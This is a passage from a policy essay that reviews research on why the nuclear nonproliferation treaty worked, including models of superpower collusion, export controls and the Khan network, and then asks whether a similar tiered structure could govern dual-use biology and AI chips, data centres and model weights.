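The pairing removes much of the problem with countries like Bolivia, as long as the model includes whatever made them uninterested in the bomb. It cannot match countries on intentions their leaders kept secret, but Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Few countries have ever sought the bomb, and historians disagree about when some of the programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the results of studies like this one.

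The CSIS review describes this as the most credible statistical answer so far, but expresses doubt that statistics can ever prove the treaty was the cause. It seems reasonable to believe that the treaty reduced the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but to put much less trust in the estimate of an almost sixfold reduction.

### Collusion between the superpowers

If some members signed under pressure, that pressure may account for part of the effect that Fuhrmann and Lupu measured. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty and the pressure depended on each other. They combine two older theories, one describing the treaty as a grand bargain that states joined willingly, and the other as a cartel through which the nuclear powers kept everyone else out.

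In one model, most states would rather forgo the bomb than live in a world where many countries have it. A few want it regardless, and the United States and the Soviet Union coerce them into going without it. This is feasible because so few states need coercing. The other states comply partly because they expect the superpowers to stop those few. The superpowers have to act together, both to share the burden and because each fears that the other would take advantage if it alone restrained its allies.

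Coe and Vaynman tested the model on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it. The data supported their predictions, and they conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. But that conclusion follows from the theory, so the evidence for it is less direct than a comparison of members with non-members.

Historians have questioned the superpowers' motive in the model. Coe and Vaynman think Washington and Moscow turned against proliferation after their allies, France and China, acquired bombs and became harder to manage. Leopoldo Nuti, one of four reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), replies that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany. In Nuti's view, the United States changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach it, which made stabilising Europe urgent. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points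 out that the model assumes two superpowers. She asks whether the United States could bear the burden of enforcing the treaty alone, and whether China would help as the Soviet Union did.

### Who joins, who needs more and who stays out

A model by the political scientist Daniel Verdier explains why the arrangement has a class of states outside it. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, imagines two rival states facing a group of nuclear powers that acts as one. Let *z* be what a state gains from having a bomb when its rival has none, and *c* the cost of building it. The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. The state joins if

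*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

The reward and the penalty together must at least equal the net gain from arming. Once it has joined, the state could still cheat. If *p* is the chance of being caught and *s* the punishment, the model's payoffs imply that a member stays honest if

*p* × (*a* + *s*) ≥ *z* − *c*

Suppose a state's net gain from arming is 6 units. If inspectors would catch half of all cheats, the reward and the punishment must together be worth 12 to deter it. If they would catch one in ten, the total must be 60. If they would catch none, no reward or punishment is large enough.

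The nuclear powers give up the least by treating states differently. States without serious rivals join on the treaty's ordinary terms. States with more to fear need something extra, such as a promise of military protection. A few, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, face rivalries so intense that the powers would have to give up more to win their consent than it is worth, so the powers leave them out and penalise them.

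South Korea belonged to the group that needed more. In the mid-1970s it planned to buy a French reprocessing plant. The United States threatened to stop supplying an American reactor under construction there and promised to maintain its military presence, and South Korea dropped the purchase. Taiwan went through something similar.

Verdier tested the model against data on whether and when 157 countries ratified the treaty. Countries in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41 percent lower than otherwise similar countries. A formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 percent. Members of the Rio Pact, which links the United States with Latin America, were an exception. They were slower to ratify, and Verdier has no ready explanation for that. The number of states already in the treaty made no noticeable difference, which is evidence against the idea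 that countries joined because everyone else had.

These figures help explain which states joined the treaty, but not which ones refrained from building a bomb. They fit Coe and Vaynman's account, in which the treaty alone was enough for many states and the superpowers had to deal with the rest separately.

The superpowers were also willing to tolerate a bomb programme when they had more urgent priorities. Research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, discussed in the same review forum, finds that the United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building weapons and, when that failed, pressed them not to test or reveal the weapons. Brands, another of the reviewers, thinks this overstates American consistency. He quotes President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, on the objections to Pakistan's programme: "we will now set that aside for the time being".

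### Whether controlling technology helped

If export controls work, countries that receive nuclear help should build bombs more often than others. Matthew Kroenig found this pattern in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) for sensitive help, such as with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Fuhrmann found a similar pattern for peaceful help in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced a military threat.

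If Fuhrmann is right, the treaty rewards its members with something that makes the bomb easier to build. But selection is a problem here too, because a government considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller disputes the link, arguing that a nuclear power programme draws attention to any secret weapons work beside it and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Kroenig's finding is easier to accept than Fuhrmann's, since it concerns the plants that can make bomb material.

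The strongest evidence against relying on controls comes from R. Scott Kemp, a former State Department adviser who studies centrifuges at MIT. For *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen of them, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Fourteen countries obtained centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to the study, as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

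Kemp concludes that technology was once a barrier but ceased to be one during the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary industry improved while the requirements for a basic centrifuge stayed the same. He thinks nearly every state could now develop one without foreign help or controlled materials, and that a secret programme would be extremely hard to detect. Declassified American and British government studies support this view. He wants governments to focus more on the reasons states want a bomb.

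A country that has built a centrifuge still has to build a weapon, and Kemp's count doesn't measure how much longer the work took without imports. Kemp would keep the controls. He accepts that they slow the spread of better centrifuges and of other ways to make bomb material, and that they make the work harder for governments that manage research badly, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's. Defenders of the controls mostly claim no more than this. A country that has to make everything itself usually needs more time, and one that buys equipment abroad may be noticed. Other governments can use the delay to negotiate or apply pressure, but it achieves little if they do neither.

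### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan's smuggling network is the main historical test of both claims. Khan took centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and it later spread to Iran, Libya and North Korea (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). The network sold both designs and parts, using middlemen in several countries, a factory in Malaysia and trading companies in Dubai. Much of this trade ran through countries that had not agreed to follow the suppliers' rules.

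In October 2003 American and British intelligence had the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, diverted to Italy. Libya, which had been negotiating with both governments, gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. Two months later the UN Security Council required every state to adopt effective export controls, whether or not it belonged to a suppliers' group.

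The controls failed to stop Khan, who traded for well over a decade, but his customers still struggled. Libya spent years buying equipment and never had a working enrichment plant. Iran had Khan's designs in the 1980s but did not announce its first reactor-grade uranium until 2006. Libya's dependence on foreign parts also allowed other governments to intercept a shipment. They would have much less warning about a country that bought nothing, which is the case that worries Kemp. Export controls therefore work best against the governments least able to build a bomb.

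Controls also weaken when suppliers compete. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that the spread of the bomb depends largely on how suppliers and buyers deal with the states that try to stop them. Without a cartel to regulate sales, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder for customers.

After 1977, the United States, Canada and Australia, which dominated uranium supply, fell out with France, West Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, which were willing to build enrichment and reprocessing plants for customers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years. Verdier estimates that countries ratified the treaty between 1977 and 1991 at about half the rate of the years before and after. During the same period, several members of the treaty, including Iraq and Libya, were breaking their obligations. The estimate is not evidence that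 the suppliers' quarrel caused the slowdown, because it only compares those years with the others and so includes the effects of everything else that changed, including the end of the Cold War.

### Whether most states wanted a bomb

Kemp's evidence against export controls is also good evidence that many governments didn't want the bomb enough to build it. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges and stopped there, and he says most of the countries he studied did the same. They seemed content to know that they could build a weapon if they had to. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats" (quoted as an epigraph in Debs and Monteiro, *Nuclear Politics*, 2016). But Brazil was developing enrichment outside the treaty at about that time, so his view did not settle what the country might do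 later.

A government's interest in the bomb also depends on what other states do. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but did not want to. He said the decision would still depend on whether West Germany acquired them, and he hoped an agreement among the great powers would mean his government did not have to choose. Norway had NATO's protection and ruled out a bomb much earlier than Sweden, which had no such protection and kept a weapons programme until 1972.

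Lack of interest is therefore a less independent explanation than it appears. Sweden's restraint depended on West Germany's, and West Germany had both American protection and, from 1975, a treaty obligation. If either had been missing, Sweden might have wanted a bomb. Most plausibly, many states never came close to wanting one, superpower protection and pressure held back most of those that might have, and the treaty let each of them see that its neighbours were holding back too. Export controls mostly delayed the spread of the bomb.

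### Five conditions for a structure like this

Verdier's two inequalities help to identify what a three-class structure needs, whatever technology it governs:

1. **A scarce and necessary input.** Nobody can build the dangerous thing without it, and few can make it. This keeps the cost *c* high and gives the leading states something to withhold.
2. **Detectable use.** The chance of catching a cheat, *p*, has to be high enough for rewards and punishments to matter.
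3. **Benefits that can be shared without the danger.** The reward *a* has to be attractive, but it must not teach members to build what they have renounced, since that would lower *c*.
4. **Agreement among the leading states.** The model treats them as a single player. If one sells what another withholds, neither the reward nor the penalty has much force.
5. **Costly exclusion.** Staying outside has to hurt, so the penalty *d* must be large.

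The nuclear case met these conditions unevenly, and some improved while others got worse. The ratings below are judgements based on the history so far.

| Condition | In 1970 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce and necessary input | Strong | Moderate |
| Detectable use | Weak for secret plants | Moderate |
| Benefits shared without the danger | Moderate | Moderate |
| Agreement among the leading states | Strong between the superpowers | Weak |
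| Costly exclusion | Weak | Moderate |

The scarce input was always the ability to turn uranium ore into bomb material, not the ore itself. If Kemp is right, many more countries now have that ability or could develop it. Detection has improved since 1970 in states that accept the Additional Protocol, but centrifuge plants are still easy to hide.

Suppliers can share nuclear electricity and medicine fairly safely, but not enrichment. Exclusion did little harm to states until suppliers tightened their rules in 1992, and the exemption of 2008 reduced the harm to India. The threat of exclusion also deters some states more than others. South Korea relied on American troops and reactor supplies and could hardly risk being shut out, while North Korea had much less to lose and built its bomb.

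Agreement among the leading states has deteriorated most. The Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy*, by a task force of former American officials and academics, reports that nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia has almost completely stopped. The Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, still sees good reasons for the big nuclear powers to cooperate, but warns that a three-way arms race with China would give other states an incentive to arm. The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* expects more countries to move closer to a weapon as technical barriers erode. The Belfer task force thinks that, apart from Iran, the countries most likely to seek a bomb soon are American allies and partners, whose restraint has depended heavily on American protection.

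## Whether the structure could govern dual-use biology

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the main treaty against biological weapons, has no privileged class of states and binds the five nuclear-weapon states like every other party. It opened for signature in 1972, four years after the NPT, and came into force in 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes its members' promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or keep such weapons. The treaty has 189 parties and no independent inspection body, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

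Verdier's model of the NPT may explain why the great powers could accept equal terms for biological weapons, because a government that expects little from a weapon does not need a special right to keep it. Many strategists thought biological weapons had little military value because they can infect the attacker's own side. President Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, citing their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" (Patrick and Barton 2024, *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*). The Soviet Union evidently expected more from them, because it joined the convention and kept its programme.

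### A ban defined by purpose

The convention does not list forbidden organisms but bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine. A government that kept the same germ to use as a weapon would break the convention, but its intent would be very hard to prove. Bijl, Cürük and Ding point out in *The INTENT Framework* that the convention's wording covers later inventions, including pathogens designed with AI, without any amendment.

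The NPT has a similar difficulty with enrichment, but nuclear inspectors can at least account for the uranium. Inspectors would learn much less from counting germs, because a small sample can grow into a large one.

With no inspectorate, accusations tend to stay unresolved. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and members could not agree whether the convention covered insects. In 2022 Russia alleged that Ukraine had American-backed weapons laboratories, and other governments rejected the claim as disinformation. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s working towards a legally binding verification system, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A working group set up in 2022 is trying again. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are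 Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

To avoid the problem of intent, Bijl and colleagues propose that assessors place each laboratory or production plant in one of four tiers, based on the technical risk of its work and on its management, carelessness and openness. The worst rating could justify an international investigation without anyone having to accuse a government of building weapons. Bijl and colleagues concede that many governments would still fear that auditors would steal commercial secrets.

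### The chemical treaty's penalty for staying out

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also has a single class of states, but it has inspectors and restricts trade with non-members. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, by Rautenbach and Kumar, describes how it works from inside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries it out. The convention's 193 members must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have, and the organisation inspects military sites and the chemical industry. The United States and Russia had by far the largest stocks, and they too had to destroy them. The United States finished in July 2023.

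The trade rules depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how much industry needs it:

| Chemicals | Trade between members | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk, little or no peaceful use** | Small amounts for limited purposes, with 30 days' notice | Banned |
| **Significant risk, some commercial use** | Allowed, with yearly declarations | Banned since April 2000 |
| **Some risk, made in large commercial quantities** | Allowed, with yearly declarations | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use and promises not to pass them on |

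Governments put these rules into their own law, as the United States does in its export regulations (eCFR). Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade measures with encouraging states to join. It is hard to know how much the measures contributed, since most governments had other reasons to renounce chemical weapons. Still, the convention shows that a treaty can put states that stay out at a disadvantage without letting any state keep the weapons.

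Copying these rules for biology would be difficult. The chemical treaty can list specific substances, and factories handle many of them in quantities large enough to leave records. A biological list would have to cover living things, many of which also occur in nature.

### The Australia Group

Biological exports already have a suppliers' group, the Australia Group. It was formed in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with imported materials. Its members, about forty governments and the European Union, agree on which chemicals, pathogens, toxins and dual-use equipment need an export licence. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, these commitments are not legally binding.

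The objections are also familiar from the NPT. Article X of the BWC promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, the same phrase as in Article IV of the NPT. Iran, Cuba and other non-aligned states have complained that a group of suppliers should not decide which members may receive what. Suppliers can reply that Article III of the BWC forbids them to help anyone obtain biological weapons, so they must be able to refuse a sale. NTI reports that transfer controls remained deeply contested at the August 2026 talks, for much the same reasons.

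The complaint is somewhat stronger in biology, because all BWC members have made the same promise and a supplier that distrusts one of them has no inspectors' findings to cite.

India's experience shows that a state can join an export control group more easily when the underlying treaty doesn't divide states into classes. India joined the Australia Group in January 2018 but is still not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It is a full member of both the biological and chemical conventions, so the Australia Group did not have to decide whether to admit a state outside the treaty. China has opposed India's entry to the nuclear group, but it does not belong to the Australia Group and had no vote there.

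### Two homes for smallpox

The closest thing in biology to a permitted class concerns one virus. After a vaccination campaign eradicated smallpox, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over, and only two sites may now hold the live virus. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* names them as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. (Variola is the virus that causes smallpox.)

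This arrangement reverses the NPT's in one respect, because the World Health Organization (WHO) inspects the two permitted sites every two years, while no one routinely searches other countries for smallpox. Inspectors visited VECTOR in November 2025 and Atlanta in April and May 2026. WHO (2026) found sustained compliance at the American site and nothing that needed immediate correction, though it asked for a plan for some lesser matters. The United States admitted the inspectors even though it had already left the WHO, an exit that Health Policy Watch also mentions.

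The privilege of holding smallpox virus is also easier to review. In 2011 the United States and Russia wanted to keep their stocks for research while other states wanted them destroyed, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. A 2010 review for the WHO had concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose, as Asher (2026) notes in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, has repeatedly postponed their destruction. In 2024 it endorsed keeping them, with another review due by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. NPT members gave up periodic decisions of this kind in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely.

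But exclusive custody works only if the two sites have all the virus. In 2014 staff at a laboratory in Maryland found six forgotten vials of it from the 1950s. An expert quoted in CIDRAP's *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak* suspects that North Korea may have some too. The same article quotes the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, as warning that advances in genetics mean someone could re-create the virus. If so, locking up the samples protects the world less than it used to.

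### What could play the part of enriched uranium

The first of the five conditions is a scarce and necessary input. Biology has several candidates, and the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Input | Is it scarce? | Is it necessary? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Samples of dangerous germs** | Only in a few cases, such as smallpox | Less than it was | Many occur in nature |
| **DNA made to order** | No, and its price keeps falling | Not for someone who has a sample | Not every company screens its customers |
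| **Laboratory equipment** | No | Yes | Hospitals, universities and industry all use it |
| **Skilled people** | No | Yes | Universities train more every year |
| **Data for biological AI models** | Partly, because some is costly to produce | Probably, for some models | Anyone who has the data can copy it |

Biology differs greatly from the nuclear case in its equipment. *US government sold off old lab equipment despite biosecurity risk* (Cathell, 2026) reports that American federal agencies sold used or surplus laboratory equipment even though it counted as a high-risk export with possible uses in biological warfare. The sales look careless, but they also show how ordinary the equipment is, whereas governments do not end up with surplus enrichment centrifuges to sell.

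DNA suppliers are a more promising place for controls. Companies that make DNA to order can check the customer and the sequence, and the members of an industry consortium already do. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, estimates in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that secure screening by every supplier could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Screening would need to be the same in every country, with no classes of states, because a buyer turned away in one country could order from another.

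### The other four conditions

Detection is the weakest condition after scarcity. Paxton (2024), in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, cites a study of 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had a programme or probably had one, three only considered it, and 18 probably never had one. Outsiders were often wrong about who was arming, and some programmes may have escaped suspicion. The same collection summarises work by the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for verifiable agreements because civilian and military biology are closely intertwined and hard for an observer to tell apart.

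Sharing the benefits without the danger is more feasible. A country can receive vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests without learning to make a weapon, much as it can buy reactor fuel without owning centrifuges. But many governments saw during the COVID-19 pandemic that rich countries with vaccine factories supplied themselves first. They have good reason to want their own factories, which require dual-use skills and equipment.

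The leading states share an interest in keeping pandemic agents from everyone else, but they do not trust one another. The US government believes that Russia runs a secret weapons programme, and Russia has made its own accusations. Some American officials also worry about what China might do with AI and biology. Still, the United States and Russia have both kept admitting the smallpox inspectors, so a narrow arrangement can last even when the states in it distrust each other.

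It would be hard to make exclusion a serious penalty, because most of the equipment has many suppliers and a government could hardly defend withholding medicine from a population to punish its rulers. Suppliers could still refuse advanced machines or research partnerships, but this would be more likely to slow a capable state than to stop it.

### Controls on pathogen data

Data for biological AI models may be the best new candidate for a controlled input. These models learn patterns from large collections of genetic sequences and experimental results, and the National Academies, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), expect them to keep needing such collections. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) cite some early evidence that leaving out data can limit a model. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left out data on certain viruses,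 and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Evo 2 improved again after further training on the kind of data that had been left out, so excluding data protects little if others can freely add it back.

The proposal sorts data into five levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data on changes that could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a discussion with Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's designers, estimates that the proposal would restrict about 1 percent of data.

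Controls would tighten with each level:

1. At the first restricted level, the data provider would manage access and keep a log of who used what.
2. At the next, users would have to prove their identity.
3. Above that, someone would have to approve each use, and researchers would work inside a secure computing facility. They would bring their programs to the data, and only checked results could leave.
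4. At the highest level, users would also have to pass screening beforehand.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for the United States. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it. Review committees would have to answer by a deadline, and scientists could appeal their decisions. Unlike many American research rules, the board's rules would also bind private companies that take no government money.

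The plan applies only to newly created data, because nobody can recall data that is already public, just as nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that models need experimental data on what viruses do to learn the most dangerous things. That may not hold, since they acknowledge that some models predict a good deal from genetic sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will need redrawing.

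The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any germ causing a significant outbreak. That is sensible, but the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that in the first days of an outbreak, when scientists most need to share data, officials may not yet know it is significant. An automatic exemption for any new human disease would address most of this worry.

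NTI has proposed similar tiers for biological AI tools, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares them with the data plan. Both proposals sort data, tools and users rather than countries. But Bloomfield and colleagues think the data rules can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts something similar. Access could also become unequal in practice, because the secure facilities would be expensive and rich countries would probably host most of them. A scientist in a poorer country might then need a foreign committee's permission to study a local disease, a problem similar to the one buyers of American reactors already face with consent rights.

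### Esvelt's case for restricting access

Esvelt makes a more urgent case for controls, arguing that a pandemic virus could kill as many people as nuclear weapons and would be far easier to obtain. He estimates that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills in 2022 to make some viruses from published information, but they did not know which virus would cause a new pandemic. Once scientists credibly identified one and published its genome, thousands of people could make it.

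Esvelt most fears people who want mass death for its own sake. Governments can usually deter other governments, and he thinks powerful states have little military use for a weapon that spreads slowly and kills indiscriminately. A member of an apocalyptic cult, however, may not care about retaliation. Few such people could discover a pandemic virus themselves, but some might be able to use a discovery that well-meaning researchers had published.

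He therefore proposes a pandemic test-ban treaty. Governments would stop research to identify viruses that could start new pandemics, as nuclear test bans stop states from testing new bombs. He also wants laboratories to carry liability insurance for catastrophic accidents. These measures would allow time for better protective equipment, early detection and cleaner indoor air. He does not expect secrecy to last, since techniques that start in leading laboratories reach people with little skill and few resources in about 12 or 13 years.

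A biological test ban would be harder to verify than a nuclear one because laboratory experiments produce no seismic signal. But Esvelt worries mainly about published results, and a ban could reduce those even if some secret work continued. Fewer than a dozen powerful countries have funded the research he wants to stop, so their governments could achieve much of the effect by ending that funding.

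Critics can question Esvelt's views on how easily a small group could carry out a biological attack and on whether a ban would slow useful science. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and a trained virologist, yet its attempt to spread anthrax failed. Esvelt replies that someone with the same training could do much more today. That is plausible, though a single case from the 1990s cannot show how much easier such an attack has become. He also believes a ban would not slow useful science, but Patrick and Barton note that some experiments with altered viruses help researchers prepare for pandemics and develop treatments.

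Even if Esvelt is right on both points, his argument does not support a privileged class of states. The obvious members would be the countries with the most advanced laboratories, but their research is what he most wants to stop, and his test ban would apply to them first.

### The case against classes of states

Disease surveillance needs help from every country, including those that a class system would exclude. At the World Health Assembly in May 2026, a speaker said that in response to a hantavirus outbreak on a ship, Britain had notified the WHO and other countries, and Argentina and Chile had donated reference material for tests to five laboratories (Rev, *World Health Assembly in Geneva*). Neither Argentina nor Chile would obviously belong to a permitted class, but both had expertise and samples that the others needed.

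States that feel cheated can withhold such help. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of a dangerous bird flu, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Governments took four years to agree on an arrangement under which companies that use the WHO's flu-sharing network give something in return. In biology, a state in the lower class could endanger the upper class by not reporting an outbreak, whereas countries without enrichment plants have no comparable leverage over those that have them.

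Sorting states into classes also does little about small groups. Patrick and Barton cite an American official's figure of 3,000 named apocalyptic groups worldwide. Very few of them could make a biological weapon, but a government's signature on a treaty does not bind them. Since 2004, the Security Council has required all states to keep such weapons from non-state groups. That makes more sense for this threat than sorting states does, although enforcement varies widely.

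The permitted class could itself be a source of danger. A rule that trusted the most advanced states would have trusted the Soviet Union, which helped draft the BWC and then broke it on a huge scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed about seventy people nearby, and the government concealed the cause. Smallpox had already escaped from another Soviet weapons site in 1971, killing three. Defectors later revealed that the country had experimented with smallpox as a weapon, according to Discover Magazine's *How the U.S. Stays Prepared for a Possible Smallpox Outbreak*.

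Licensing laboratories therefore seems more promising than licensing states. A laboratory's quality does not always match its country's wealth, and inspectors could judge each laboratory on its work. Licensing particular states makes most sense in cases like smallpox, where the virus has disappeared from nature, few scientists need it and the holders accept inspection. Even a well-run laboratory can employ someone who misuses its germs. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist with authorised access to dangerous germs, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

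## What in AI could be controlled as enrichment is

Biology has no input that is both as scarce and as necessary as enriched uranium. AI may have one in the advanced chips that companies use to train models. Training means running a huge number of calculations over text and other data to adjust the model's weights until it performs well. Regulators use the total number of these calculations, called operations, as a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be.

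### Chips, data centres, weights and algorithms

The supply chain for advanced chips depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the American company Nvidia dominates design. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making chips depend on a single company.

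Developers connect thousands of chips in a data centre. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 20,000 chips uses more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The largest data centres cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and power supplies, so other governments can find most of them, though a determined government could hide one underground or inside a factory. Even when a data centre is visible, outsiders can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

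Weights and algorithms are information. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Algorithms are the methods that turn data and computing power into a trained model, and researchers can often describe a new one in a short paper.

| Input | Who makes it | Can outsiders detect its use? | Can others copy it? |
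|---|---|---|---|
| **Enrichment (for comparison)** | Four companies have almost all industrial capacity | Fairly well at declared plants, poorly at secret ones | Only by building centrifuges, which usually takes years |
| **Advanced chips and the machines that make them** | TSMC, ASML, Nvidia and a few others | Production is easy to see, but chips are hard to trace after sale | Only with a very advanced industry |
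| **Large data centres** | Mostly American and Chinese companies | The building usually, its calculations only with the operator's help | Only with chips, money and electricity |
| **Model weights** | AI developers | Hardly at all on private hardware | Yes, perfectly and almost for free |
| **Algorithms** | Researchers at companies and universities | Hardly at all | Yes, once someone publishes or leaks them |

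### The case for compute

Sastry and colleagues gave an early and detailed argument for controlling compute, the processing power that chips supply. Large clusters are detectable, and few companies can make the chips. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. No one has that control over a published algorithm, and the United States failed when it tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. Compute is also easy to measure. An inspector who knows the number and type of chips in a building can estimate how large a model they could train in a month.

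Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with uranium needs some adjustment. Data goes through a chip much as uranium goes through a centrifuge, so the chip corresponds to the centrifuge, the data centre to the enrichment plant, and the trained model to the enriched uranium. This version captures the main difficulty of enrichment, which is that one plant can serve both peaceful and military purposes. The same cluster could train a model to design medicines or to attack computer networks.

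Chips are harder to police than uranium for two reasons. First, they aren't radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them the way they can detect nuclear material. Second, an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which narrows down the uranium's possible uses. There is no similarly simple test for a capable AI model, which has far more possible uses.

AI companies are looking for a measure of this kind. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for its rival Anthropic that this loss does not depend on the second stage, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*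 (2026) reports that three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own index of ability. Limiting loss alone would be like limiting the uranium a plant takes in and ignoring what comes out. Anthropic would rather have outside evaluators test the finished models and examine the labs' internal work.

### Whether chips are scarce enough

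Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. In their view, chips do not meet this condition, because smugglers already move them, Chinese companies can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

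Enrichment would not fully pass this test either. Kemp's work on centrifuges suggests that many countries could develop them without foreign help, and that nuclear export controls mostly caused delay. Horowitz and Kahn accept that chip controls can cause delay too, so the dispute is mainly about how long. Barnett expects a fairly long delay, since new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. But China has strong reasons to hurry, and it could do a lot with chips somewhat worse than the best.

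### Weights that anyone can copy

Horowitz and Kahn also point out that software spreads in a way that nuclear material cannot. A common reply is that physicists in many countries learned how a bomb works, but few governments got one because enriched uranium and plutonium remained hard to make. On this view, leaks of AI knowledge do not matter much as long as chips stay scarce.

The reply works for algorithms but not for weights. Someone with a bomb design still has to obtain the material, but someone with a model's weights already has the product of the expensive process. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to this. The nearest equivalent would be enriched uranium that its owner could duplicate. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but that a single small cluster can then run it.

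The number of chips a thief has still limits what they can do with a stolen copy of a model. A few chips are enough to run it for a small group, but serving thousands of users takes thousands of chips. Chip controls would therefore do little to stop a terrorist who needs one dangerous answer, but would do more to hinder a government that wants to run a model at scale.

Copying also makes disarmament hard to prove. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare its uranium with its production records. Barnett observes that if a government said it had deleted a dangerous model, other states could not confirm that no copy remained. Controls on AI therefore have to take effect before a developer finishes training, whereas nuclear inspections can still be useful after a government has produced the material.

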